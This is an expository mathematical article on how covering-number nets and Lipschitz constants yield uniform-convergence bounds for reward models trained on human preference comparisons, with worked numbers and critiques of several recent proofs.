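# Covering-number and Lipschitz arguments for uniform convergence in reward models learned from human feedback

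## What does training a reward model minimise, and what has to be proved about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In the standard version, people compare pairs of responses, engineers fit a separate *reward model* to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores the reward model gives its responses. The reward model replaces people at this stage because training requires scores for far more responses than people could read.

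People supply a finite number of comparisons, but the reward model has to score responses they never saw, so a good fit to those comparisons is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Statistical learning theory has a classical guarantee called *uniform convergence*, which says that, with high probability, the average loss on the sample is close to its expected value for every setting of the model's parameters at once. The usual proof covers the parameter set with a finite net of points, then uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, to extend the bound from those points to the rest of the set.

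### From a human choice to a loss

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical comparison in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to blame a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it. A person reads both and picks the polite one. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice form one data point.

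The reward model r_θ(x, y), with adjustable weights θ, returns a single number for a prompt x and a response y. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a score. For two responses y and y' to the same prompt, the difference r_θ(x, y) − r_θ(x, y') is the *margin*.

A margin is not yet a prediction about people. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link: a person prefers y to y' with probability σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Zeng and colleagues derive this from a picture of noisy judgement. The person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, their difference has σ as its cumulative distribution function, and the formula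 drops out. (This is an assumption about people, and real choices can violate it.)

Suppose the reward model scores the polite email 2.5 and the curt one 1.5. The margin is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the polite email is σ(1) = 0.731. The loss on a comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is therefore −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the person chose the polite email, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if they chose the curt one.

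| Margin in favour of y | Predicted probability that y wins | Loss if the person picks y | Loss if the person picks y' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

The last two columns always differ by exactly the margin. A confident prediction raises the loss much more when it is wrong than it lowers the loss when it is right.

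Training looks for the θ that makes the full set of observed choices most probable. For independent comparisons that probability is a product, and taking its logarithm, flipping the sign and dividing by n turns the search into minimising the average of −log σ(margin), where each margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Zeng and colleagues accordingly note that the data do not determine a unique best reward function unless the score of a reference response is fixed first.

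### Where reward models stand in 2026

The recipe above developed over about five years. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated in November 2026, traces it from 2017 experiments with Atari games to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, where it was the central part of training. Lambert writes that RLHF "is now just one piece of post-training", alongside imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Where a program can check the answer, developers have good reason to use it instead of a learned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a test suite gives the same result every time and has fewer flaws to exploit than a learned score. Learned rewards are still used where no such check exists, such as for judging whether a response is helpful.

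*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Amazon, an eight-stage pipeline that ends with reinforcement learning against a Bradley–Terry reward model. This stage was put last to shorten the time during which the language model could learn to game the score. It still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Human choices also remain in use at the frontier, where Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers.

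Some developers have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that judge responses by writing text. NVIDIA used one to train the chat specialist described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, but Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. The mathematics below concerns scalar Bradley–Terry models, which are trained with the loss −log σ(margin).

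### The loss on the sample and the loss that matters

The *empirical loss* L̂(θ) is the average of −log σ(margin) over the n collected comparisons. The *population loss* L(θ) is the expected value of the same quantity on a fresh comparison from the distribution that produced the data. L measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices, but computing it would take infinitely many new comparisons, so training minimises L̂ instead.

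Even a perfect reward model has a population loss above zero. If people prefer y in a comparison with probability 0.731, a model that gives it the correct margin of 1 has a loss of 0.313 when they choose y and 1.313 when they don't. The average is 0.582, and no other margin gives a lower one. A raw loss of 0.6 could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how much people disagree. Theorists instead work with the *excess loss*, L(θ̂) − L(θ*), where θ̂ is the parameter that minimises the empirical loss and θ* is the one in the same class that minimises the population loss.

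How far apart can L̂ and L be? For a single θ fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality answers this. It applies to averages of independent quantities that stay within a known range, so suppose that the comparisons are independent and that every margin lies between −A and A. The loss then runs from log(1 + e^(−A)) to log(1 + e^A), a range of width exactly A, and for any ε > 0

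P( |L̂(θ) − L(θ)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/A²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability η and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − η,

|L̂(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ A √( log(2/η) / (2n) ).

Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets, which held 29,506, 53,502 and 75,815 comparisons after filtering. Their reward model scored the chosen responses above the rejected ones by an average of 4.2 to 6.7 points, depending on the dataset. Bradley–Terry scores have no built-in limit, so a theorist must assume the limit A or an engineer must enforce it. Given these averages, A = 10 is reasonable. The formula for the bound does not include the number of parameters, and with n = 75,815 and η = 0.05 it gives 0.049. This is fairly small compared with 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

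### Why a bound for one parameter is not enough

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply at θ̂, because training chooses θ̂ using the same comparisons that make up L̂. Each loss term at θ̂ therefore depends on the whole dataset, so the terms are not independent and their average is not an unbiased estimate of L(θ̂).

The damage can be large. The lecture notes *Generalization* give the example of randomly initialising 100 neural networks, training none of them and keeping whichever fits the data best. Suppose we do the same with 1,000 worthless reward models. For each model and each comparison, a separate fair coin toss sets the margin of the response the person chose to +1 or −1. The loss is 0.313 when the margin is +1 and 1.313 when it is −1, so every model has a population loss of 0.813.

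A candidate chosen before the data are collected will agree with about 50 of 100 comparisons. Since the losses here span a range of 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts its empirical loss within 0.136 of its expected loss, 0.813, with probability at least 95%, which means at most 63 agreements. But the best of the thousand candidates typically agrees with about 66. Its empirical loss is then 0.653, lower than the 0.693 of a model that expresses no preference, but its expected loss on new comparisons is still 0.813.

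Hoeffding's inequality still holds here, since any particular candidate's empirical loss differs from its expected loss by more than 0.136 with a probability of only about 0.7%, well inside the 5% allowed. Among a thousand candidates, though, about seven will differ by that much, and choosing the lowest empirical loss means choosing from those whose empirical loss is too low. The inequality guarantees that for each θ, most datasets are representative. But different parameters can have different unrepresentative datasets, so training requires the stronger guarantee that most datasets are representative for all θ at once.

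An easy way to avoid this problem for a single finished model is to test it on comparisons held back from training. The fitted parameter doesn't depend on those comparisons, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. This stops being true if somebody uses the same held-out set to choose among many models, because the chosen model then depends on that set. Held-out testing is good practice, but it evaluates one model after the money has been spent. A theorem about how many comparisons will suffice, or about any algorithm that fits a reward model as one of its steps, needs a guarantee that holds before the data arrive.

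### From uniform deviation to excess loss

The quantity to control is the *uniform deviation*, the largest value of |L̂(θ) − L(θ)| over all parameters in the set. A short piece of algebra shows why it is enough. Add and subtract the two empirical losses:

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) = [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ̂) − L̂(θ*)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because θ̂ has the lowest empirical loss of any parameter. Each outer bracket compares the two kinds of loss at a single parameter, so neither can exceed the uniform deviation. Hence

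excess loss ≤ 2 × uniform deviation.

Suppose we add one decent candidate to the thousand useless ones. It also gives margins of +1 or −1, but it agrees with people 60% of the time, so its population loss is 0.713 and it is θ*. If it agrees with exactly 60 of the 100 comparisons and the luckiest useless candidate agrees with 66, training picks the useless one. The three brackets are then 0.813 − 0.653 = 0.16, 0.653 − 0.713 = −0.06, and 0, which add up to an excess loss of 0.10. In about nine out of ten datasets of this size, some useless candidate matches or beats the decent one. With 10,000 comparisons, the luckiest useless candidate agrees with about 5,160 and the decent one with about 6,000, so training picks the decent one almost every time.

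The bracket at θ* needs only Hoeffding's inequality, because θ* depends on the population and not on the sample. Only the bracket at θ̂ is difficult to bound. The middle bracket relies on exact minimisation, which real training does not achieve. Lambert reports that engineers most commonly make a single pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. If training stops with an empirical loss within τ of the minimum, the bound becomes twice the uniform deviation plus τ.

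A small uniform deviation guarantees a small excess loss, but the excess loss can also be small when the deviation is large. With only the thousand useless candidates, the uniform deviation is typically at least 0.16, yet the excess loss is exactly zero because no candidate is better than any other.

For a finite list of candidates, we can bound the uniform deviation by adding up the individual failure probabilities. A reward model's parameters vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates, and this sum alone gives no useful limit on how large the uniform deviation can be.

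## How does a finite net control every parameter at once?

Two reward models with almost identical parameters give almost identical scores, so a dataset that misrepresents one misrepresents the other by almost the same amount. The proof therefore doesn't need to treat every model as a separate risk. It picks a finite set of representative parameters, a *δ-net*, such that every parameter lies within distance δ of at least one of them.

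Suppose engineers freeze a language model and train only the linear layer that turns its final internal state into a score. The frozen network maps a prompt x and a response y to a vector φ(x, y) of d = 4,096 numbers, a common width for a mid-sized model. The score is r_θ(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. Suppose also that θ and φ(x, y) both have Euclidean length at most 1. Theorists often make such assumptions. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes features of length at most 1 and parameters from a ball of radius R.

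Fitting this model is logistic regression, with the feature difference φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') as the input. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, a set of lecture notes, works through the whole proof for logistic regression, and the derivation here largely follows it. (Sutherland writes η for the radius of the net and δ for the failure probability, the reverse of the convention here.)

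### Covering the parameter set

Assume the set Θ of allowed parameters is closed and lies inside a ball of radius B in d dimensions. The open balls of radius δ around the points of Θ together cover Θ. A closed and bounded set in d dimensions is *compact*, which means that finitely many of these balls are enough to cover it. The centres of those balls form a δ-net.

Compactness guarantees a finite net but doesn't bound its size, and the proof needs a bound. We can get one by comparing volumes. We choose any point of Θ, then a second point more than δ away from the first, then a third more than δ away from both, and continue until no such point remains. Every point of Θ is then within δ of a chosen point, since otherwise we could have chosen it too, so the chosen points form a δ-net.

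Now draw a ball of radius δ/2 around each chosen point. No two of these balls overlap, because their centres are more than δ apart, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius B + δ/2. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most

N(δ) ≤ ((B + δ/2) / (δ/2))^d = (1 + 2B/δ)^d

of them. The same limit explains why the choosing has to stop.

With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound of 201 points in one dimension, though 100 well-placed points are enough. In 4,096 dimensions the bound is 201^4096, or about 10^9434. If Θ is the whole ball, N(δ) is at least (B/δ)^d, which is 10^8192 here, because the net's balls of radius δ must together have at least the volume of the ball they cover.

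Those two numbers differ by a factor of 10^1242, but the final bound depends only on the logarithm of N(δ), which is between 18,863 and 21,722. The best possible net would improve the bound by about 7%. In base 2, the upper figure is 7.65 bits per parameter, so choosing a net point is somewhat like rounding every entry of θ to 8-bit precision.

The net's points should belong to Θ itself. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of proof for a function fitted to recorded runs of a policy, not to human comparisons. They correctly argue that a cover of the whole ball also covers any set inside it, but some of the centres may lie outside the smaller set, where their assumptions about the loss need not hold. Sutherland avoids this problem by choosing separated points within the set, as above, which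 gives the same count.

The argument also depends on d being finite. In infinite dimensions, the unit ball contains infinitely many mutually perpendicular unit vectors, each √2 away from every other. A ball of radius 0.5 can hold at most one of them, so no finite net of that radius exists.

### Adding up the failure probabilities

The net depends only on Θ and δ, so we can fix it before collecting any comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies at each net point. Let M be the width of the range of the loss on a single comparison.

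The chance that at least one of several bad events occurs is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. This is the *union bound*. It gives

P( |L̂(θ) − L(θ)| ≥ ε at some net point ) ≤ 2 N(δ) exp(−2nε²/M²).

Set the right-hand side equal to the tolerated failure probability η and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − η, the gap at every net point is at most

M √( (log N(δ) + log(2/η)) / (2n) ).

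The thousand worthless reward models from earlier show how little this step can widen the limit on the gap. With 100 comparisons and M = 1, the 95% limit was 0.136 for one model fixed in advance, and it is √(log(40,000)/200) = 0.230 for all thousand at once. The luckiest model typically had a gap of 0.16, which is above the first limit but below the second.

The union bound doesn't require the bad events to be independent, and here they are strongly dependent. Neighbouring net points have nearly the same loss on every comparison, so their gaps tend to be large or small together. Adding their failure probabilities as if the events never overlapped considerably overestimates the chance that at least one occurs. Sharper techniques such as chaining partly reduce this overestimate.

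A sum over 10^9434 points can still be small because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially as n grows. Enough comparisons will bring each point's share of the failure probability down to 10^(−9436), which makes the sum 0.01. But N(δ) grows exponentially with d, so for a fixed accuracy, the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

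### From the net to the parameters in between

Write ℓ_θ(z) for the loss of parameter θ on comparison z, and suppose that

|ℓ_θ(z) − ℓ_θ'(z)| ≤ Λ ‖θ − θ'‖

for every comparison and every pair of parameters. This makes Λ a Lipschitz constant of the loss. An average of functions with this property has it too, with the same constant, and so does an expected value. L̂ and L therefore both change by at most Λδ over a distance δ.

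Take any θ in Θ and let θ' be its nearest net point. Going from L̂(θ) to L(θ) by way of θ' gives

|L̂(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ |L̂(θ) − L̂(θ')| + |L̂(θ') − L(θ')| + |L(θ') − L(θ)|.

The first and last terms are each at most Λδ. The proof pays the Lipschitz cost twice because it has to travel to the net point on the empirical loss and back again on the population loss. The middle term is the gap at a net point, which the union bound already controls. So, with probability at least 1 − η,

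**uniform deviation ≤ 2Λδ + M √( (log N(δ) + log(2/η)) / (2n) ).**

This covers the fitted parameter θ̂, even though Hoeffding's inequality did not apply to it directly. The net point nearest to θ̂ also depends on the data, but this doesn't matter because the bound holds at every net point simultaneously.

Both losses need to be Lipschitz, and the simplest way to ensure this is to assume it for the loss on each comparison, as above. Liu and colleagues assume it separately for the empirical loss, whereas for the population loss they cite an assumption that its *gradient* is Lipschitz. On a bounded ball, a function with a Lipschitz gradient is also Lipschitz, but with a different constant. Their stated rate therefore still holds, though the constant in their proof is wrong.

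### Lipschitz constants for preference losses

For a differentiable function of one variable, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of its slope. The change between two points is the integral of the slope between them, so its size can't exceed that maximum times the distance. Each constant can therefore be found with a short calculus calculation.

The sigmoid has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/4, reached when both are 1/2. The sigmoid is therefore 1/4-Lipschitz.

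The log loss −log σ(z) has slope −(1 − σ(z)), whose absolute value is always below 1, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz. The slope approaches −1 as z goes to minus infinity. There the model assigns high probability to the wrong preference, and each extra unit of margin in the wrong direction adds almost one unit of loss.

Some analyses replace the log loss with the squared loss (σ(u) − y)², where u is the margin and y here is a label, equal to 1 or 0 depending on which response the person chose. Write s for σ(u). When y = 0, the slope in u is 2s · s(1 − s) = 2s²(1 − s). Its derivative in s is 4s − 6s², which is zero at s = 2/3, so the maximum slope is 2 · (4/9) · (1/3) = 8/27, or about 0.296. By symmetry, the slope when y = 1 has the same maximum size, at s = 1/3. A cruder calculation multiplies the largest slope of the square, 2, by the largest slope of the sigmoid, 1/4, and gets 1/2, which is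 too large because the two factors don't reach their maximums at the same s.

| Function of the margin | Absolute slope | Lipschitz constant | Steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(z) | σ(1 − σ) | 1/4 | z = 0 |
| −log σ(z) | 1 − σ | 1 | approached as z → −∞ |
| (σ(z) − 1)² | 2σ(1 − σ)² | 8/27 | σ = 1/3 |
| σ(z)² | 2σ²(1 − σ) | 8/27 | σ = 2/3 |

These constants bound how fast the loss changes with the margin, but we need to bound how fast it changes with θ. Suppose each score is K-Lipschitz in θ. A margin is the difference between two scores, and one score can rise while the other falls as θ changes, so the margin is 2K-Lipschitz in θ. Multiplying 2K by each loss's constant gives Λ = 2K for the log loss and Λ = 16K/27 for the squared loss.

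For the linear reward model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |⟨θ − θ', φ⟩| ≤ ‖θ − θ'‖ ‖φ‖, so K is the largest feature length, 1, and Λ = 2. (In a deep network that trains all its layers, finding a usable K is much harder.)

### Why the log loss needs bounded rewards

Hoeffding's inequality requires a finite M, so with the log loss the margins must be bounded. In the running example, the limits on θ and φ keep every score between −1 and 1, so every margin lies between −2 and 2, and M = 2.

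Uniform convergence can fail without this requirement. Suppose a reward model gives a margin of A in favour of a response that people choose 9,999 times out of 10,000. The loss is close to zero when they choose it and close to A when they don't, so the population loss is about A/10,000. A sample of 1,000 such comparisons has about a 90% chance of containing no exceptions, and the empirical loss is then close to zero. The gap between the two losses is a harmless 0.001 if A = 10, but 100 if A = 1,000,000. If the parameters can grow without limit, so can A, and the uniform deviation is infinite.

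More comparisons wouldn't help. A larger sample would include exceptions, but their rate would rarely be exactly one in 10,000, and A multiplies any difference.

Sutherland notes that weaker conditions on how often large losses occur can replace a strict bound, and that limiting the length of θ is essentially equivalent to the common practice of penalizing large weights. The squared loss avoids part of the problem because it always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scores. The argument still needs bounded parameters to keep the net finite and bounded features to keep the Lipschitz constant finite.

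### The bound in numbers

For the linear reward model, B = 1, d = 4,096, M = 2, Λ = 2 and η = 0.05.

With n = 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.01, the Lipschitz term 2Λδ is 0.04 and the sampling term is 2 × √((21,722 + 3.7)/200,000) = 0.659. The uniform deviation is therefore at most 0.70 with probability at least 95%.

With 100,000 comparisons, the theorem's guarantee for the trained model is useless, because it is weaker than what we can prove about θ = 0 without any data. The model with θ = 0 gives each response in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is 0.693. Margins can't exceed 2, so no model in the class can have a loss below log(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.127. The excess loss of θ = 0 is therefore at most 0.566. The largest of Chang and colleagues' preference datasets had fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so the guarantee for it would be even weaker.

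With n = 10,000,000 and δ = 0.001, the Lipschitz term is 0.004 and the sampling term is 0.079, which gives an informative bound of 0.083. The excess loss is at most twice the uniform deviation, so it is at most 0.166. But only the loss at θ̂ needs the net. Hoeffding's inequality at θ* adds 0.001, which lowers the limit on the excess loss to 0.084. Sutherland uses this approach, splitting the failure probability between the two parts. Liu and colleagues use the simpler factor of 2, which gives the same rate.

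A bound of 0.1 requires about 6.7 million comparisons, or roughly 1,600 per parameter. Even this requires limiting margins to at most 2, so the reward model can never predict a preference with probability above 0.881. The reward model of Chang and colleagues, by contrast, had average margins above 4. If we let θ have length up to 5, margins can reach 10, M rises to 10, the net gets larger, and the two bounds become 3.80 and 0.44.

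With the squared loss, the bound is still too loose to be useful for the smaller dataset. When M = 1, Λ = 16/27, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.34, which is more than the squared loss of 0.25 from predicting a probability of 1/2 for every comparison.

The upper bound of 0.70 holds for every distribution of comparisons that satisfies the assumptions, so the true gap can be far smaller.

### Choosing the radius

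The radius δ appears only in the proof and doesn't affect the reward model, so we can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. Increasing δ reduces the number of points in the net, which makes the sampling term smaller, but it also leaves parameters farther from their representatives.

| δ | log N(δ), at most | Lipschitz term | Bound, n = 100,000 | Bound, n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
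| 0.1 | 12,470 | 0.400 | 0.899 | 0.450 |
| 0.01 | 21,722 | 0.040 | 0.699 | 0.106 |
| 0.001 | 31,135 | 0.004 | 0.793 | 0.083 |
| 0.0001 | 40,565 | 0.0004 | 0.901 | 0.090 |

Dividing δ by ten divides the Lipschitz term by ten but adds only about 9,400 to log N(δ), because log N(δ) grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Making δ too small is therefore much safer than making it too large. With 10 million comparisons, a net ten times too fine adds 0.007 to the error bound, while a net a hundred times too coarse adds 0.367.

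Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero shows that the Lipschitz term at the best radius is roughly the sampling term divided by 2 log(1 + 2B/δ). For 100,000 comparisons, the best radius is about δ = 0.016, where the Lipschitz term is 0.064 and the sampling term is 0.629. Even at this radius, the guarantee is their sum, 0.693, which is the same as the loss of a coin flip.

Papers rarely optimise like this. Liu and colleagues set the radius to 1/√n, so the Lipschitz term shrinks at the same rate as sampling error and the uniform deviation is of order √(d log n / n). In the running example, that choice gives 0.740 at n = 100,000. Sutherland uses a somewhat smaller multiple of 1/√n to get a simple closed formula, which gives 0.81 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.092 for 10 million. Both choices give the same rate, but the constants matter when the bound is close to useless.

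One can also apply the union bound without a net. A computer that stores each parameter in 16 bits can represent only 2^65,536 values of θ, so the union bound applies to them directly, with no Lipschitz constant. The natural logarithm of that number is 45,426, which gives bounds of 0.953 for the smaller dataset and 0.095 for the larger one. The net ignores differences too small to affect the loss, which improves the bounds, but only by about a quarter for the smaller dataset and an eighth for the larger one.

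### When the parameter set is small

The covering argument is much easier with few parameters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies preference data from ordinary users of a chat service, some of whom compare responses carefully while others click at random. Each user has an unknown attentiveness a between 0 and 1. With probability a, the user judges properly and picks the stronger model's response with probability μ. Otherwise, the user picks at random. The overall chance of picking the stronger model's response is therefore 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2), and the log loss has a Lipschitz constant of (μ − 1/2)/(1 − μ) in a.

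One pair of models in the experiments had μ = 0.74, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.92 and a loss range of 1.05. Most of the experiments simulated only 50 comparisons per user. A net of 50 points with radius 0.01 covers every possible attentiveness, and the 95% bound on the uniform deviation is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a single value fixed in advance. Covering every value instead of one therefore raises the bound by about half. With 4,096 parameters and 100,000 comparisons, it multiplies the bound by about 80.

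The Lipschitz constant depends heavily on μ. For another pair of models, whose quality differed more, μ was 0.98, which raises the constant to 24. As μ approaches 1, an attentive user almost never picks the weaker response, so the loss on such a choice grows without limit. Unbounded rewards cause the same difficulty.

### The version without rates

A *uniform law of large numbers* shows that the uniform deviation goes to zero as the data accumulate. It doesn't give a rate, but it requires weaker assumptions. *Users as Annotators* states a standard version and uses it in proving that its estimates of users' attentiveness converge to the true values. The parameter set must still be compact, but the loss on a comparison z only has to be bounded in absolute value by some H(z) and have a Lipschitz constant G(z), where H and G can be unbounded if their expected values are finite.

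The proof keeps the net but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the ordinary law of large numbers. For a fixed radius δ, the net is finite and does not change as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the gap between empirical and population loss converges to zero at each net point. Because there are finitely many net points, the largest of these gaps also converges to zero. Parameters between net points add at most δ times the sum of the sample average of G and its expected value, and this bound approaches 2δ·E[G]. The uniform deviation is therefore eventually at most slightly above 2δ·E[G]. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the uniform deviation converges to zero.

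For linear rewards, this removes the need for a bound on the margin. The loss is at most log 2 plus the absolute margin, so if θ lies in a ball, it is enough for the length of φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') to have a finite average. However, the theorem gives no value of n at which the deviation is below 0.1 or any other threshold, so it can't be used to show how many comparisons an alignment method needs.

### Where the technique came from

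The oldest result of this kind is the 1933 theorem of Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli on how well a sample reveals a distribution. For any fixed number t, the fraction of the sample at or below t converges to the true probability. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem extends this to all t simultaneously, and its proof is the same argument in one dimension. The proof applies the law of large numbers at finitely many values of t that divide the distribution into slices of small probability. Both the sample fraction and the true probability can only increase with t, so neither can change much between neighbouring grid points. For reward models, a Lipschitz constant limits the change between grid points instead.

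Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the logarithm of the covering number in 1956 as ε-entropy, which many authors now call *metric entropy*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, its original purpose was to investigate whether functions of three or more variables can be built by composing functions of fewer variables. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) developed the subject at length in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. Entropy concerns how many small sets are needed to cover a set, and capacity concerns how many well-separated points fit inside it. These correspond to the two counts in the volume argument.

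Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced their theory of uniform convergence in 1968 and published it in full in 1971. They worked with classes of yes-or-no rules, where a tiny change in a parameter can flip an answer, so there is no useful Lipschitz constant. They counted the different patterns of answers that a class can produce on n examples. A threshold on a line, for example, produces at most n + 1 of the 2^n possible patterns. If the count grows only polynomially with n, a union bound over patterns works even when the set of rules is infinite. Unlike a net, the patterns depend on the data, so the usual proof adds a step that compares the sample with a second, imaginary one.

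A scalar reward model's scores vary smoothly with its parameters, so the natural version of the argument uses a metric and a Lipschitz constant. Computers have now checked some of this version's main components. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of more than 1,000 results for the proof assistant Lean 4, including the covering bound for a Euclidean ball.

Many of these texts call the net an *ε-net*, where ε is a distance. The term has another meaning in computational geometry, where an ε-net of a collection of points is a subset with at least one point in every rectangle, or other chosen type of range, that contains at least a fraction ε of the collection.

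## Which claims about learning from human feedback rest on this argument?

A covering argument gives a guarantee for fitted parameters only if the net covers them, though quantities fixed before the data are collected need no net. We can therefore test a published proof by checking which quantities its net covers and which others depended on the data.

Four recent proofs apply covering arguments to very different sets. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) covers the networks that could serve as a reward model. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the preferences one person might hold. Liu and colleagues cover the parameters of a function that adjusts a reward, and *Users as Annotators* covers the possible levels of a user's attentiveness.

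| Proof | Set covered | Distance | Lipschitz constant | Bound | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Reward networks with p weights, D layers and width W | Largest difference in any score | 1 per unit of margin, for the log loss | Order √(p(D log W + log n)/n) for a fixed list of responses | The network's favourite response is nearly as good as the best one |
| Wang and colleagues | Preference vectors of one user | Euclidean | L, assumed | Lδ + √(log(2N(δ)/η)/(2n)) | Low loss at a few preferences implies low loss at those in between |
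| Liu and colleagues | p parameters of a reward adjustment | Euclidean | Assumed | Order √((p log n + log(1/η))/n) | The fitted adjustment is close to the ideal one |
| *Users as Annotators* | Attentiveness, from 0 to 1 | Absolute difference | (μ − 1/2)/(1 − μ) | Order √(log n/n) | The estimated distribution of attentiveness converges to the true one |

Only Luo and colleagues bound the loss of a reward model fitted to comparisons, and they then bound the quality of the responses it selects.

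### A net made of networks

Luo and colleagues assume that every prompt has the same fixed list of possible responses. A prompt is a vector of d numbers between 0 and 1 (d is now the number of inputs, not parameters), and the network scores each response on the list. They want to bound the *regret*, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the network scores highest, averaged over prompts.

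Earlier, we compared the fitted model with the best one in its class. Luo and colleagues compare it with the true reward function r*, which may not be in the class at all. This adds one term to the usual algebra:

L(r̂) − L(r*) ≤ 2 × uniform deviation + approximation error.

The approximation error is the lowest population loss of any network in the class minus the loss of r*. A larger network reduces this error but requires a larger covering net, which raises the bound on the uniform deviation.

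Their net consists of functions instead of parameter vectors. Two networks are within δ of each other if no score on any prompt differs by more than δ. This makes the Lipschitz step almost trivial. The margins differ by at most 2δ, and so do the log losses, which makes the total Lipschitz cost 4δ. (The paper has half this amount because it overlooks that both scores in a margin can change. The slip is harmless, since it sets δ = 1/n.)

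The difficulty moves to counting the functions. Luo and colleagues use an earlier result by one of them, Guohao Shen, for networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1. For one network, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

p [ D log(2W) + log(32(D + 1)/δ) ] − D log(W!).

The depth D appears because a small change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, and each layer can magnify it by up to a factor of W. Keeping the final scores within δ may therefore require the weights to be accurate to roughly δ/W^D.

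One network in the experiments has depth 4, width 64 and 10 inputs, which gives about 13,200 weights. Its training set has 16,384 comparisons between two responses. The proof uses a separate network for each response, so the logarithm of the covering number is about 923,000, or 35 for each weight in the two networks. In the linear example it was about 5 per parameter. True margins in the experiment lie between −4 and 4, so the loss has a range of 4. The bound on the uniform deviation comes to 21, which is useless because an average of losses with a range of 4 can't be off by more than 4.

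The proof also needs a small repair. Luo and colleagues define the range of the loss from the largest value of the true reward, but then apply Hoeffding's inequality to every network in the net. The assumption allows a network's scores to be much larger than the true reward. Clipping the scores to the true reward's range fixes this and changes only the constants. It doesn't enlarge the net, because clipping never moves two scores further apart.

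### How fast the error falls, and how large the network must be

The approximation error depends on how smooth the true reward is. Luo and colleagues measure smoothness by a number β. Roughly, β = 1 means that the reward changes at a bounded rate, and larger values mean that its higher derivatives are bounded too. They fix the width, let the depth grow with n, and choose the growth rate that makes the two error terms shrink equally fast. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess loss is then of order

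n^(−β/(d + 2β)).

With d = 10 and β = 1, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. If the input were the 4,096-dimensional feature vector from the linear example, halving the bound would take 2^4098 times as many.

The same net can give a better rate. Luo and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant, which allows an error of ε in the scores to raise the loss by up to 2ε. But the population loss is flat at the true reward, where it has its minimum, and for the Bradley–Terry model the increase is at most ε²/2. Rebalancing the two terms with this bound gives a rate of n^(−2β/(d + 4β)), which improves the exponent in the example from −1/12 to −1/7 and requires a shallower network.

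Luo and colleagues present their result as guidance for practitioners on choosing depth and width. If we apply their formulas to their own experiment, with n = 16,384 comparisons, and take β just below 1, where the constants are smallest, we get a width of 1,140 and a depth of about 10,800. Such a network has around 14 billion weights, nearly a million per comparison. The error bound has a factor of (log n)² and several constants that the paper leaves unspecified. Even if those constants were all 1, the bound on the squared error of the scores would stay above 1 until n exceeded 10^60.

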